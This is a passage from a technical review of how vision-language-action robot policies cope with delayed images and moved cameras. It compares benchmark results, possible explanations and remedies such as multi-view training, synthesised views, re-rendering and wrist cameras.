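CE-VLA's encoder on the robot, which processes the current image, accounts for only part of its advantage over OpenVLA-OFT. On LIBERO-Object with delays of up to ten steps, the full system succeeds in 94.2% of attempts. Without the encoder it succeeds in 80.6%, compared with 3.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. With the encoder but without delayed images in training, it succeeds in 84.6%. A policy can apparently learn to act on images up to half a second old, at least in a simulated scene where little moves except the arm and the object it carries.

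Peng and colleagues also ran ten attempts per condition on a real Franka arm, with still and moving objects. With 400 milliseconds of added round-trip delay, VLASH succeeded in 60% of attempts with still objects and 30% with moving ones, while CE-VLA succeeded in 90% with both. With a full second of added delay, VLASH failed every time, while CE-VLA succeeded in 80% of attempts with still objects and 70% with moving ones. The difference at 400 milliseconds with still objects could easily be chance, but the differences at one second are too large to be chance. These tests delayed only the link to the server, so the encoder on the robot always had a current image.

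## Why a moved camera breaks a policy

When someone bumps the third-person camera's stand, the images stay sharp and current, but every object appears in a different part of the picture.

### How far objects appear to move

If a camera 1 metre from a mug turns by 5°, the mug appears to move by about 8.7 centimetres (1 m × tan 5°). A common robot gripper opens 8 centimetres wide, so a robot that reaches for the apparent position misses the mug. With a focal length of 300 pixels, the same turn shifts the mug by 26 pixels in the image, almost the width of two of the encoder's 14-pixel patches.

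Other camera movements change the image differently. If the camera slides sideways, near objects shift by more pixels than distant ones. If it moves back to twice the distance, a 20-centimetre gap between gripper and mug looks the way a 10-centimetre gap did before. If it swings around the table while pointing at the centre, an object at the centre of the table stays in the middle of the image, but moving right in the image now corresponds to a different direction on the table.

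The correct motion stays the same in all these cases, as long as the policy gives its commands relative to the robot's base. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) states this condition because a policy that gave commands in the camera's coordinates would need different commands for the same motion after the camera moved.

A policy that steers by the gap between the gripper and the mug in the image could still reach the mug after the camera turns. A 5° turn moves both by about 26 pixels, so the gap hardly changes.

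Such a policy could even cope with some rotation of the view. If a camera that looks straight down rotates by an angle θ around its line of sight, the policy moves the gripper by the full gap at each replan, but in a direction that is wrong by θ. The remaining error is 2 sin(θ/2) times the previous one. At 15°, a 20-centimetre gap shrinks to 5.2, 1.4 and 0.4 centimetres over three replans, but at 60° it does not shrink.

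However, ordinary training doesn't force a policy to steer by the gap. With one fixed camera, it can also learn which spot on the table each part of the image corresponds to, and take the gripper's position from the joint readings. Both strategies produce the same commands on the training recordings, but only steering by the gap still works if the camera is bumped. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) describes the second strategy as memorising coordinates for one camera position, and reports that π0, trained from a single viewpoint, succeeded in only 6.3% of attempts after a 15° shift.

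### Moved cameras in LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-MOR

In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues move only the third-person camera. Besides the changes in distance and the wide swings around the scene, they include smaller disturbances in which the camera stays in place and turns by 2° to 10°. These are the success rates before they filtered the tasks:

| Policy | Clean (%) | Moved camera (%) | Relative robustness (%) |
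|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 78 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 61 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 60 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_m | 97.6 | 57.9 | 59 |
| OpenVLA-OFT_w (no wrist camera) | 95.3 | 16.8 | 18 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 17 |
| NORA | 87.9 | 4.0 | 5 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 5 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 1 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The wrist camera probably accounts for much of OpenVLA-OFT's advantage over OpenVLA-OFT_w, because its view is the same as in training. It doesn't explain the 50-point gap between π0 and π0-FAST, which share a vision-language model. Fei and colleagues offer no explanation for that gap.

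For some policies, a view from a moved camera may be worse than no view. The three policies that Fei and colleagues tested with a blacked-out third-person image all did far better than π0 does with a moved camera. A black frame contains no false positions for the policy to act on.

Chen and colleagues test smaller shifts in LIBERO-MOR, with these success rates:

| Policy | Up to 5° and 1 cm (%) | Up to 10° and 3 cm (%) | Up to 15° and 5 cm (%) |
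|---|---|---|---|
| TBD-VLA | 66.5 | 62.5 | 49.5 |
| π0.5 | 68.5 | 46.0 | 31.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 58.5 | 43.0 | 29.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 63.0 | 46.0 | 29.0 |
| UniVLA | 46.0 | 28.0 | 24.5 |

As in LIBERO-MOR's other tests, the decline from the mildest to the strongest camera shift is more informative than the scores themselves. π0.5 loses 37 points and TBD-VLA loses 17.

A 15° camera turn shifts the apparent position of an object 1 metre away by about 27 centimetres. TBD-VLA still succeeds in half its attempts, although a policy that reached for the apparent position could never grasp the object. Some turns are smaller than the 15° maximum, and the policy may also use a wrist view or remember where the target usually is. Even so, these policies can't all rely entirely on fixed positions in the third-person image.

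A steady shift tends to do less harm than a shaking camera. At the strongest shake setting, with turns of up to 8.4°, π0.5 succeeds in 23.5% of attempts, about half its rate under a steady shift of up to 10°. TBD-VLA, OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7 show the same pattern with a smaller gap. When the camera shakes, the target's apparent position jumps each time the policy replans, so the gripper may never settle on it.

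### Misaligned features

One explanation, from *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is that a new viewpoint pushes the visual encoder's output outside the range that the rest of the network has learned to interpret. The paper argues that the rest of the network still has the skills needed for the task.

They tested this by freezing π0.5 and training only a small correction to its image tokens, called Feature Token Modulation:

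F̂ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β.

F contains the image tokens, each a list of 2,048 numbers. γ and β are lists of the same length, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If an entry of a token is 0.80 and the matching entries of γ and β are 0.1 and −0.2, the corrected entry is (1 + 0.1) × 0.80 − 0.2 = 0.68. Every token gets the same correction, so there are only 4,096 numbers to learn.

The larger variant, Feature Linear Adaptation, changes the encoder itself. It adds a matrix BA to the weights W of each linear layer, where B and A are narrow matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than W. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, B and A of width 16 contain 32,000 numbers, compared with a million in W. LoRA, a common way to retrain large networks, also adds a matrix of this form. Li and colleagues compared their methods with LoRA applied to the whole policy.

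Each method learned from one demonstration per task, recorded from the new viewpoint. The table gives average success over the four LIBERO suites with moved cameras.

| Change to π0.5 | Trained parameters | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 48.5 |
| Feature Token Modulation | 4 thousand | 87.1 |
| Feature Linear Adaptation | 4.7 million | 90.8 |
| LoRA on the whole policy | 467 million | 90.3 |

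If π0.5's clean success rate is about 97%, as Chen and colleagues measured, the scale and shift alone recover roughly four fifths of the lost success. Feature Linear Adaptation adds 3.7 points, about half of which comes from LIBERO-Long, where success rises from 70.0% to 77.5%. Its success rate falls only from 94.6% with small camera movements to 87.9% with large ones.

Adding a few trainable parameters is not enough to repair the policy. Li and colleagues also tried adding learned tokens, with 131,000 parameters, alongside the image and text tokens. The policy then averaged 75.1% success across moved cameras, lighting, textures and blur or fog, below the unmodified policy's 83.6%.

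These results are good evidence that π0.5 can act from a new viewpoint without retraining its language model or action head, but weaker evidence about why. Feature Token Modulation cannot move information from one patch to another, so it does not shift the mug back to its old place in the image. A constant β could instead work as a label that identifies the camera position for later layers. π0.5 was pretrained on many camera arrangements and may already be able to use such a label. Alternatively, the correction may weaken misleading features, so that the policy relies more on the wrist camera.

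Li and colleagues' supporting theorem does not settle the matter either. It states that the policy's actions change by at most L · ε, where ε measures how far the corrected features are from the average training feature, and L limits how quickly actions change with features. But setting γ to −1 and β to that average would make ε zero, and the policy would then receive the same features whatever the camera showed.

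A simple test would be to learn the correction from one moved camera and apply it to another. The correction should still help if unfamiliar viewpoints all distort the features in a similar way, but not if β is specific to one camera position. Li and colleagues also adapted π0.5 to a new viewpoint on a real Franka arm and describe consistent success in five tasks. They report 90.7% success after adaptation from imperfect demonstrations, but don't break this down by task.

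### An unknown camera pose

A policy needs the camera's position and orientation (its extrinsics), at least implicitly, to turn a position in the image into a position on the table. A policy trained with several cameras has to work out from each image where the camera is. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that policies often infer this from the background. For example, the edge of a table reveals the camera's position as long as the robot always stands at the same place beside the table.

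The experiment used six simulated tasks, each in two versions. In the fixed version, the robot, table and floor keep the same arrangement. In the randomised version, the robot's place on the table and the table's place on the floor both vary, so a policy can't use the background to work out where the camera is relative to the robot. The experiment left out the wrist camera to isolate the effect on third-person views. ACT, a small imitation-learning policy, did worse in the randomised version of all six tasks.

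Jiang and colleagues then gave the policies the camera's position directly, as a description of the line of sight through each pixel. Each description consists of six numbers, known as Plücker coordinates:

r = (d, m), with m = p × d.

The first three numbers, d, give the direction of the line. The other three, m, are the cross product of d with any point p on the line, such as the camera's centre. Together, d and m determine where the line is in space.

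For example, put the robot's base at the origin and the camera at (0.5, 0, 1), half a metre to one side and 1 metre up. For a pixel that looks straight down, d = (0, 0, −1) and m = (0, 0.5, 0). The length of m, 0.5, is the distance in metres between the line and the robot's base. If the camera slides 10 centimetres further to the side, m becomes (0, 0.6, 0) while d stays the same. If the camera turns, d changes too.

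ACT and SmolVLA process this map of rays with a small network and join the result to the image features. Diffusion Policy, which has no pretrained encoder, takes the six numbers as extra image channels alongside red, green and blue. The table gives success from new camera positions, first without and then with the rays.

| Task | ACT (%) | Diffusion Policy (%) | SmolVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 33.6 → 60.6 | 29.1 → 51.1 | 19.6 → 54.4 |
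| Pick and place a can | 26.7 → 30.9 | 23.1 → 39.3 | 56.0 → 70.0 |
| Assemble a square part | 10.8 → 18.7 | 2.0 → 2.4 | 22.0 → 26.4 |
| Push | 29.9 → 37.5 | 20.0 → 30.3 | 39.0 → 43.8 |
| Set an object upright | 22.9 → 34.6 | 9.5 → 20.7 | 23.6 → 33.4 |
| Roll a ball | 28.7 → 29.7 | 19.9 → 23.7 | 27.6 → 30.4 |

Every result improves, although the smallest gains could be chance. SmolVLA, the only VLA policy of the three, rises from 31% to 43% average success. ACT gains most in the randomised scenes, as expected if the rays replace information it otherwise takes from the background.

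Jiang and colleagues saw no benefit when they supplied the same extrinsics as a single token instead of one ray per pixel. With a single token, the network has to infer the geometry of every pixel itself.

They also ran ACT and Diffusion Policy on a real UR5 arm, with green cloth over the background to hide fixed landmarks. Rays improved both policies in all three tasks, but each result comes from only 21 attempts.

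This explanation fits policies trained with many cameras better than those in LIBERO-Plus, most of which learned the LIBERO tasks from a single third-person viewpoint. A policy trained with one camera does not need to infer where the camera is. Adding rays would not help because, as *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out, the ray map would be the same in every training image, so the policy could not learn what a change in it means. Policies given rays still need varied cameras in training, but they need fewer. In a test on one task, Jiang and colleagues found that a policy without rays needed several times as many cameras to reach the same success rate.

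Someone also has to measure the camera's new position after it is bumped, and the measurement may be wrong. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* cites a policy based on object outlines whose success fell from 98% to 64% when the camera's recorded position and angle were off by 1 centimetre and 5°. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* avoids the measurement by training its model, CamVLA, to predict the camera's position from the image.

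### Joint readings as a shortcut

Proprioception gives the gripper's exact position, so a policy that receives it has less need to locate the gripper in the image. That could make the policy less likely to learn the gap between gripper and object, the one quantity that would stay the same if the camera moved.

*VIEWPACT* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how heavily policies rely on joint and gripper positions by setting these readings to zero during use on the original LIBERO tasks. ACT's success rate fell from 64.6% to 19.3%, and two versions of Diffusion Policy fell from 65.1% to 1.6% and from 52.7% to 0.9%. π0.5 hardly changed, from 96.6% to 96.5%.

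They then retrained the policies without the readings. ACT reached 67.8%, slightly better than with them, so the original ACT had depended on information that was not necessary. The two versions of Diffusion Policy recovered to 50.5% and 45.0%, still below their original rates.

None of these tests moved a camera, and other results count against the shortcut as a general cause. OpenVLA has no proprioception, yet it succeeds in only 1.1% of LIBERO-Plus attempts with a moved camera. π0.5 barely uses proprioception and still loses about half its successes in the tests by Li and colleagues. In LIBERO-MOR, TBD-VLA depends heavily on proprioception, succeeding in only 0.5% of attempts without it, but it is the most tolerant of the five policies under the strongest camera shift. UniVLA depends on it less, succeeding in 55% of attempts without it, but tolerates moved cameras worst.

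Tu and colleagues' own remedy, ViewPACT, does more than remove the readings. It is an ACT policy that acts from images alone and has an additional task in training, which is to estimate the positions and orientations of the gripper and the target object relative to the camera. The training loss is

L = L_act + λ · L_geo,

where L_act is the error in the actions, L_geo is the squared error in the estimated poses, and λ sets the balance between them. The demonstrations all come from one fixed viewpoint. The pose examples come mostly from simulated images with many camera positions, for which Tu and colleagues need no recorded actions.

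In simulation, they tested five tasks from unseen viewpoints:

| Additional training task | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.4 |
| Estimate the gripper's pose | 45.2 |
| Estimate the object's pose | 55.2 |
| Estimate both | 78.4 |

Estimating the poses of both the gripper and the object adds 41 points, compared with a combined 25.6 points from estimating each alone. In the laptop-opening task, estimating only the gripper's pose lowered success from 36% to 12%, while estimating both raised it to 89%. This is consistent with the geometry, since a policy needs both poses to determine the gap between gripper and object.

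Tu and colleagues tested policies on a real two-armed robot, with ten attempts at each of four tasks from each of four new camera viewpoints. ViewPACT succeeded in 109 of 160 attempts (68.1%), while ACT trained only on the demonstrations succeeded in 5 (3.1%). The best alternative, which added synthesised views to the training data, had a success rate of 30.6%. ViewPACT's success rate fell from 78.8% with smaller camera shifts to 57.5% with larger ones.

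The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of geometry, since ViewPACT also saw many more viewpoints and backgrounds in training than plain ACT. But varied images alone were not enough. In simulation, Tu and colleagues trained another version with the same camera positions and pose task, but with the robot and objects arranged randomly instead of as they were at moments in a successful attempt. Its results were unstable and sometimes worse than plain ACT's. On the real robot, using simulated demonstrations as extra action data gave 17.5% success, compared with 28.8% for simulated pose data.

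### Compatible explanations with different reach

The three explanations mostly fit together. A policy without information about its camera's position can produce features that its later layers process incorrectly, and correcting those features may supply the missing information. Readings from the robot's joints can make the problem worse by letting the policy succeed in training without locating its gripper in the image.

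These explanations do not apply equally to every policy. Dependence on joint readings cannot explain the failures of OpenVLA or π0.5, though it may matter for policies like ACT. Guessing from the background can explain failures only in policies trained with varied cameras. Misaligned features are the broadest explanation but also the least specific, because almost any visual change that harms a policy will alter its features.

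Proprioception can also be useful when a system ties it to the image. *PAIR* (2026) retrains the visual encoder using joint readings combined with camera rays, so the encoder learns how the arm's known position relates to the camera image. ViewPACT instead withholds joint readings from the policy, but both methods push the encoder to represent where the robot is relative to the camera.

No study has tried all three remedies on one VLA policy with the same camera shifts. A direct comparison would train π0.5 with rays, joint readings, both, or neither, then measure how much Feature Token Modulation still helps in each case. If it helped little once the policy had rays, the missing camera position would be the more likely cause of the problem.

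## Extra training views and re-rendered images for moved cameras

Engineers have two ways to make a policy work from a new camera position. They can train the policy on the same demonstrations seen from many positions, or they can leave the policy unchanged and, while the robot works, re-render each image as it would look from the original camera position.

### Recording with more cameras

Extra views take little extra work to record, since the operator performs the task once while every camera films it. The recorded commands are correct for every camera's images, provided the commands are expressed relative to the robot's base.

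Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Viewpoint Generalization*, tested this in the simulator RoboTwin 2.0, with possible camera positions every 10° along an arc around the table. One policy learned from the front camera (0°) only, and another from views between −20° and +20°. The single-view policy's success dropped sharply when the test camera was at −20°, −10°, +10° or +20°, especially on tasks that need precise contact. The multi-view policy did much better at all four positions, though it also lost some accuracy. Its training probably included those four positions, given the 10° spacing. If so, the test shows that one policy can learn several views, but gives little evidence of how it would handle views absent from its training.

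More surprisingly, the extra views also helped when the camera stayed at 0°. The table gives Diffusion Policy's average success on four tasks, all tested from the front. In the last column, side views replace some of the front views, so the number of recordings stays the same.

| Views in training | Side views added (%) | Side views substituted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° only | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Up to ±10° | 37.0 | 21.0 |
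| Up to ±20° | 49.0 | 25.5 |
| Up to ±30° | 43.0 | 21.0 |
| Up to ±40° | 37.0 | 19.0 |
| Up to ±50° | 27.5 | 16.0 |
| Up to ±60° | 25.0 | 14.5 |

π0 follows a similar pattern, with 29.0% from the front view alone, 41.0% with views up to ±30° and 33.5% with views up to ±60°. Cai and colleagues suggest that nearby views add useful geometry, while distant ones look so different that the task becomes harder to learn. An engineer who expects large camera shifts may therefore have to give up some accuracy at the usual position.

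Distorting the existing images takes even less work, but it made the policy worse. With the same number of recordings, random rotation lowered average success from 12.5% to 4.5%, and random perspective changes lowered it to 4.0%. A flat distortion cannot reveal the other side of a mug, or shift near objects further than distant ones as a real camera movement does.

### Choosing where to put the camera

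If each new view needs new recordings, it makes sense to choose the camera positions carefully. *Strategic Vantage Selection for Learning Viewpoint-Agnostic Manipulation Policies* (Vasudevan, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) presents a search method called Vantage. It starts with a policy trained from one view, retrains copies of it on data from a few other positions, and measures each copy's success across a grid of test views. A statistical model then estimates how well each untried position would work and how uncertain that estimate is. Vantage next tries positions where the estimate is high or very uncertain, an approach known as Bayesian optimisation.

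The test views cover 180° horizontally and 90° vertically. Vasudevan and colleagues compared Vantage against random positions and a regular grid, training 32 models per task and policy for each method. "Behaviour cloning" in the table is a basic imitation-learning policy.

| Policy and task | Original (%) | Grid (%) | Random (%) | Vantage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, pick and place | 37.0 | 22.1 | 66.1 | 83.2 |
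| Diffusion Policy, lift | 50.4 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
| Diffusion Policy, fit a square part | 2.4 | 2.4 | 12.1 | 14.8 |
| Behaviour cloning, lift | 6.9 | 9.2 | 23.2 | 23.5 |
| Behaviour cloning, pick and place | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Behaviour cloning, fit a square part | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Vantage beats random positions by a large margin in only one row. In the others, nearly all the gain comes from trying many extra views and keeping the best model. That selection uses the same kind of test views as the final score, so all three methods would probably score somewhat lower on fresh views. The experiments were run only in simulation and included no VLA policy. Retraining a network with billions of parameters for 32 rounds would take a lot of compute.

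### Synthesising views that no camera recorded

A handful of cameras still leaves gaps between them. Gottam, Rueckert and Dave (2026), in *InfiNoVA*, fill the gaps with computed images:

1. Five synchronised cameras, spread over a half circle, film each demonstration.
2. For every time step, software builds a 3D model of the scene from the five images. The model consists of many small, coloured, partly transparent blobs, a technique called Gaussian splatting. The software works out the camera positions itself, so nobody has to measure them.
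3. The system renders the blobs from up to 15 new positions, between 0.6 and 1.2 metres from the workspace and anywhere from table height to directly overhead.
4. It combines these views into as many as 100 virtual episodes per demonstration, each with the original wrist images and commands.

This turned 70 demonstrations of a task into 7,000 episodes. Gottam and colleagues trained SmolVLA on them and tested it on four tasks with a real SO-101 arm, making 100 attempts per task. They also tested VISTA, an earlier method by Stephen Tian and colleagues that generates each new view from a single image.

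| Training data | Test cameras | Average success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original views | Original positions | 65.3 |
| Original views | Random positions | 7.5 |
| With VISTA's views | Random positions | 7.5 |
| With InfiNoVA's views | Random positions | 40.5 |

InfiNoVA recovers 57% of the success lost to the random camera positions, while VISTA recovers none of it. For the pick-and-place task, Gottam and colleagues also trained a policy on the real images from all five cameras. This policy succeeded in 24% of attempts from random positions, compared with 6% for the single-view policy and 40% for InfiNoVA.

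The denser views may not explain the whole difference between 24% and 40%. Gottam and colleagues trained their policies for the same number of passes through the data, so a policy with a larger dataset was trained for more steps. Training a five-camera policy for as many steps as InfiNoVA's would show whether the extra steps account for some of the difference.

### Errors in synthetic views

VISTA must generate whatever the source camera could not capture. After Gottam and colleagues adapted its image generator to their robot, it inserted objects from the wrong tasks, such as adding two sponges from the stacking task to a pick-and-place scene. In one episode it left out the cube at one moment and the bowl at another, then added a second cube where the bowl should have been while the gripper was holding the first.

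Such an image is harmful because it is still paired with the original command. If the bowl is missing, the policy learns to release a cube over an empty table. An error in lighting or texture does less damage because the command still suits the scene.

InfiNoVA avoids most invented objects because its blobs come from five real images of the same moment. Its images are still far from exact, with a typical pixel error of about 37 grey levels relative to real photographs from the same positions, compared with 45 for VISTA (converted from the published signal-to-noise ratios). This modest difference is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference in success, so the kind of error probably matters more than the amount.

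Cai and colleagues' method, RoboNVS, needs only one ordinary video. It estimates the depth of each pixel, builds a surface from the depths and renders that surface from a new angle. A video generator then fills only the holes in the rendered images. In simulation, adding these views to the training data raised success at pressing a bell from 10% to 76%, compared with 12% for views from a generator adapted in the same way as VISTA's. On a real Franka arm, RoboNVS raised the number of successes across three tasks from 8 to 37 out of 60 attempts. All these tests used the original camera position, so they show that the synthetic images are useful for training but don't measure how well the policy handles a moved camera.

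Both unfavourable results for VISTA's approach come from developers of competing methods, but they agree on the cause, which is that an image can look plausible but show the wrong state of the task.

### Transforming the image and the action together

Rotating an image while keeping the command unchanged makes learning harder, because the same arm movement then corresponds to a different direction in each picture. *Pix2Act* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by expressing the action in the image itself. Its policy predicts the paths that four points on the gripper would follow in the images from two wrist cameras. Triangulation then turns each pair of image points into a position in space by finding where the two cameras' lines of sight meet.

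During training, the system rotates each wrist image by up to 30° and shifts it by up to an eighth of its width and height. It applies the same change to the path:

p′ = R(α) · p + t,

where p is a point on the path, R(α) rotates it by the angle α, and t is the shift. A point at (40, 0) pixels from the image centre moves to (34.6, 20) after a 30° rotation. The path still leads to the same part of the object, so the policy can learn to move "towards the handle" whichever way up the handle appears.

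On four simulated tasks, this augmentation raised average success from 51.0% to 69.3%. Huang and colleagues also randomly rotated the third-person camera of a real UR5 arm during two tasks. Pix2Act was unaffected, while Diffusion Policy failed at both tasks.

Pix2Act may have passed that test partly because it relies little on the third-person camera. In simulation, removing that view reduced its performance by only 2.8 points. Its training also rotated and shifted the third-person images without changing the action, which would teach the policy to rely on them less. The experiment did not separate these effects or move the wrist cameras, whose positions the triangulation depends on. Pix2Act learns from scratch rather than from a pretrained vision-language model, so it is unknown whether a VLA policy would gain as much.

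### Redrawing the training view while the robot works

Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *AnyCamVLA*, leave the policy's parameters untouched and change only its input. Their method works as follows:

1. Before the task, an engineer records the position, angle and focal length of both the training cameras and the current cameras, all in one coordinate system.
2. At each control step, the current cameras take their images.
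3. A separate network called LVSM receives these images with the camera data and draws the scene as it would look from the training positions.
4. The unchanged policy receives the redrawn images and predicts its commands as usual.

LVSM has 171 million parameters, about a twentieth as many as π0.5, and renders two 256-by-256-pixel images in 36.55 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. Heo and colleagues report an added delay of about 30 milliseconds per frame. That is far below the 250 to 500 milliseconds at which late images harm most policies, but they warn that the delay could matter in very fast-moving scenes.

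The third-person camera in LIBERO was moved by up to 15 centimetres and 60°. For comparison, π0.5 was retrained on demonstrations rendered from 50 other camera positions. The table gives average success over the four suites.

| Policy | Small shift (%) | Medium shift (%) | Large shift (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.4 | 72.2 | 45.0 | 69.9 |
| π0.5, retrained on extra views | 87.6 | 87.9 | 86.2 | 87.2 |
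| π0.5 with redrawn images | 96.4 | 94.8 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 85.2 | 54.9 | 46.2 | 62.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT with redrawn images | 95.2 | 83.8 | 77.8 | 85.6 |

The redrawn images evidently have flaws, which affect some policies more than others. After large camera shifts on LIBERO-Object, π0.5 succeeds in 98.2% of attempts with redrawn images, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in only 49.6%.

The method also works for a displaced wrist camera, which can do even more harm. Heo and colleagues found that a 3-centimetre shift can halve the success rate. On LIBERO-Long, π0.5 averaged 28.6% success with a moved wrist camera, 83.1% after retraining on extra views and 88.6% with re-rendered images.

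The longer π0.5 was retrained, the less often it succeeded from the original viewpoint. When the extra views came from only one of the ten tasks, success from new viewpoints fell on the other nine. The drop at the original viewpoint seems to contradict Cai and colleagues, who found that extra views helped there. But their policies started at 12.5% and 29.0% and had much room to improve, whereas π0.5 already performed well on LIBERO and could lose more of what it had learned.

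### Why simpler corrections fall short

Heo and colleagues also tried simpler ways to restore the old view on LIBERO-Long, again with a moved third-person camera:

| Images given to π0.5 | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged images from the moved camera | 49.0 |
| Images warped as if the scene were flat | 31.7 |
| Pixels moved using exact depth | 81.1 |
| LVSM without adaptation to the simulator | 33.2 |
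| LVSM with adaptation | 88.6 |

The flat warp puts the table back in the right place but misplaces everything above it. If an overhead camera 1 metre above the table, with a focal length of 300 pixels, moves sideways by 15 centimetres, a gripper 20 centimetres above the table will be about 11 pixels from its correct place in the warped image. That is almost 4 centimetres on the table. Warping with exact depth fixes this error but leaves holes and ragged edges, and a real depth camera would add its own errors.

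LVSM was trained on videos of real homes, so it produced blurred or distorted simulator images until Heo and colleagues trained it further on 491 rendered scenes. Those scenes had the same robot and workspace layout as the test but different objects and surfaces. This training needed only images from known camera positions, with no robot demonstrations.

On a real Franka arm, they used LVSM unmodified. They replaced one of the two camera views with a view from another position and ran four tasks ten times each. Without correction, π0.5 moved close to the object but missed the precise grasp. With redrawn images, it succeeded about as often as it did from the training viewpoint. They also demonstrated the robot working with handheld cameras, including an iPhone, whose position the system calculated from printed markers on the table, but they reported no success rate for this.

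The method can fail when the only camera is far from its training position or when large parts of the scene are hidden. If a box hides the mug from the moved camera, LVSM has to fill in what the old camera would have captured, much as VISTA does. But the policy acts on LVSM's image immediately, whereas a bad image from VISTA matters less because it is one of thousands used in training. The published tests mostly don't cover the single-camera case, since the other camera always stays in place in LIBERO and one of the two views did not change on the real robot.

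### Requirements and tested shifts

| Method | Camera calibration | New data | Computing time | Shift tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-view demonstrations (Cai and colleagues) | None during use | Synchronised views of each demonstration | Ordinary training | ±20°, simulation |
| Vantage | Known positions for recording | Demonstrations from each position tried | 32 retrained models per task and policy | ±90° horizontally, ±45° vertically, simulation |
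| InfiNoVA | None | Five synchronised views of each demonstration | About 7 minutes per episode, before training | Random positions in front of a real robot |
| Pix2Act | Two wrist cameras | Demonstrations with those cameras | Training from scratch | Random rotation of a real third-person camera |
| AnyCamVLA | Old and new positions and focal lengths | None for the policy; rendered scenes for use in simulation | About 37 ms for two images, throughout use | Up to 15 cm and 60°, simulation; one new position on a real robot |

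The scores behind these rows are not comparable, because the robots, tasks and starting success rates differ. In Heo and colleagues' own comparison, which is the closest to a direct one, redrawing beat retraining by about 7 points for the third-person camera and 5 for the wrist camera. That comparison assumed the camera positions were known exactly, which favors redrawing because the retrained policy did not need them.

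On a real robot, an error in the camera's measured pose shifts objects in the re-rendered image. If the recorded angle is wrong by 2°, a mug 1 metre away appears about 3.5 centimetres from its true place. Re-rendering therefore suits workshops that can recalibrate the camera whenever it moves, and it lets them keep their existing policy. Where cameras may move unnoticed, training on varied views is safer because it does not require the camera's pose to be known.

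## Wrist cameras, multiple views and 3D input

Retraining and re-rendering both use the cameras a robot already has. An engineer can also mount a camera somewhere else or add one that measures distance.

### What a wrist camera keeps constant

A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so the fingers always appear in the same part of its image. When a mug is midway between the open fingers, the image looks much the same whether the mug is on the left or right of the table, or on a table 10 centimetres higher. A policy can learn to move until the object is between the fingers and apply that rule in all these places. A third-person camera gives a different image for each position of the mug.

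The wrist camera also works at close range. With a focal length of 300 pixels, 1 centimetre spans 15 pixels from 20 centimetres away, but only 3 pixels from 1 metre. From 20 centimetres, however, an image 224 pixels wide covers only about 15 centimetres of table, so the robot may not see the plate while it picks up the mug.

*Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands* (Hsu, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared hand and third-person camera views using small policies without internet pretraining. In simulation, an arm had to pick up a cube. Each policy received one of the two views, plus the gripper's position. At test time, the table's height, its texture or the other objects on it changed. A real Franka arm did a similar task with a sponge.

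| Test | Hand view (%) | Third-person view (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, imitation learning | 92.2 | 64.4 |
| Simulation, reinforcement learning | 94.7 | 46.6 |
| Real arm, imitation learning | 52.0 | 20.0 |

The simulated scores average the three best results of each training run, so they are somewhat optimistic. On the real arm, both policies succeeded in 85% of attempts under training conditions, and the gap appeared only when conditions changed. In simulation, the hand view's advantage under reinforcement learning was smaller for new table textures. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the image augmentation that the method already uses.

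### When a third-person view harms

The hand view is not always enough, so Hsu and colleagues also trained policies on both views. They used reinforcement learning on six simulated tasks and tested the policies with objects in positions outside the training range.

| Camera input | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Hand view | 69.6 |
| Third-person view | 55.6 |
| Both | 67.4 |
| Both, with a bottleneck on the third-person view | 84.4 |
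| Both, with a bottleneck on each view | 51.8 |

The averages combine tasks where adding the third-person view helped with tasks where it hurt. The hand view was sufficient for pressing a button and inserting a peg, and adding the third-person view clearly lowered success in new positions. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the extra view lets a policy overfit to details of the training scenes. In two harder tasks, the target started outside the hand camera's view. The hand view alone did worse than the third-person view alone in these tasks, and the two together did much better than either. In one of them, the policy with only the hand view eventually learned to "zoom out" to see more.

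The bottleneck limits how much detail the policy can take from the third-person image. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each feature, and the policy receives a random value from that distribution. Training adds a penalty for each feature,

½ (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²),

multiplied by a weight β. A feature with μ = 0 and s = 1 for every image costs nothing and carries no information. A feature with μ = 2 and s = 0.5 costs about 2.3, so the network keeps it only if it improves the policy's predictions enough. Which side of the table the target is on may be worth the cost, while the exact look of the training scene is probably not.

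Hsu and colleagues chose β using a sample of the test positions, which gives the bottleneck an advantage over the plain combination. Their policies were also far smaller than VLA policies, which may be less likely to overfit to one view because they are pretrained.

### OpenVLA-OFT with and without its wrist camera

For VLA policies, the most detailed comparison is the one by Fei and colleagues between OpenVLA-OFT and OpenVLA-OFT_w, which has no wrist camera. These are the LIBERO-Plus success rates before filtering:

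| What changed | With wrist camera (%) | Without (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1 | 95.3 | +1.8 |
| Third-person camera's position | 59.7 | 16.8 | +42.9 |
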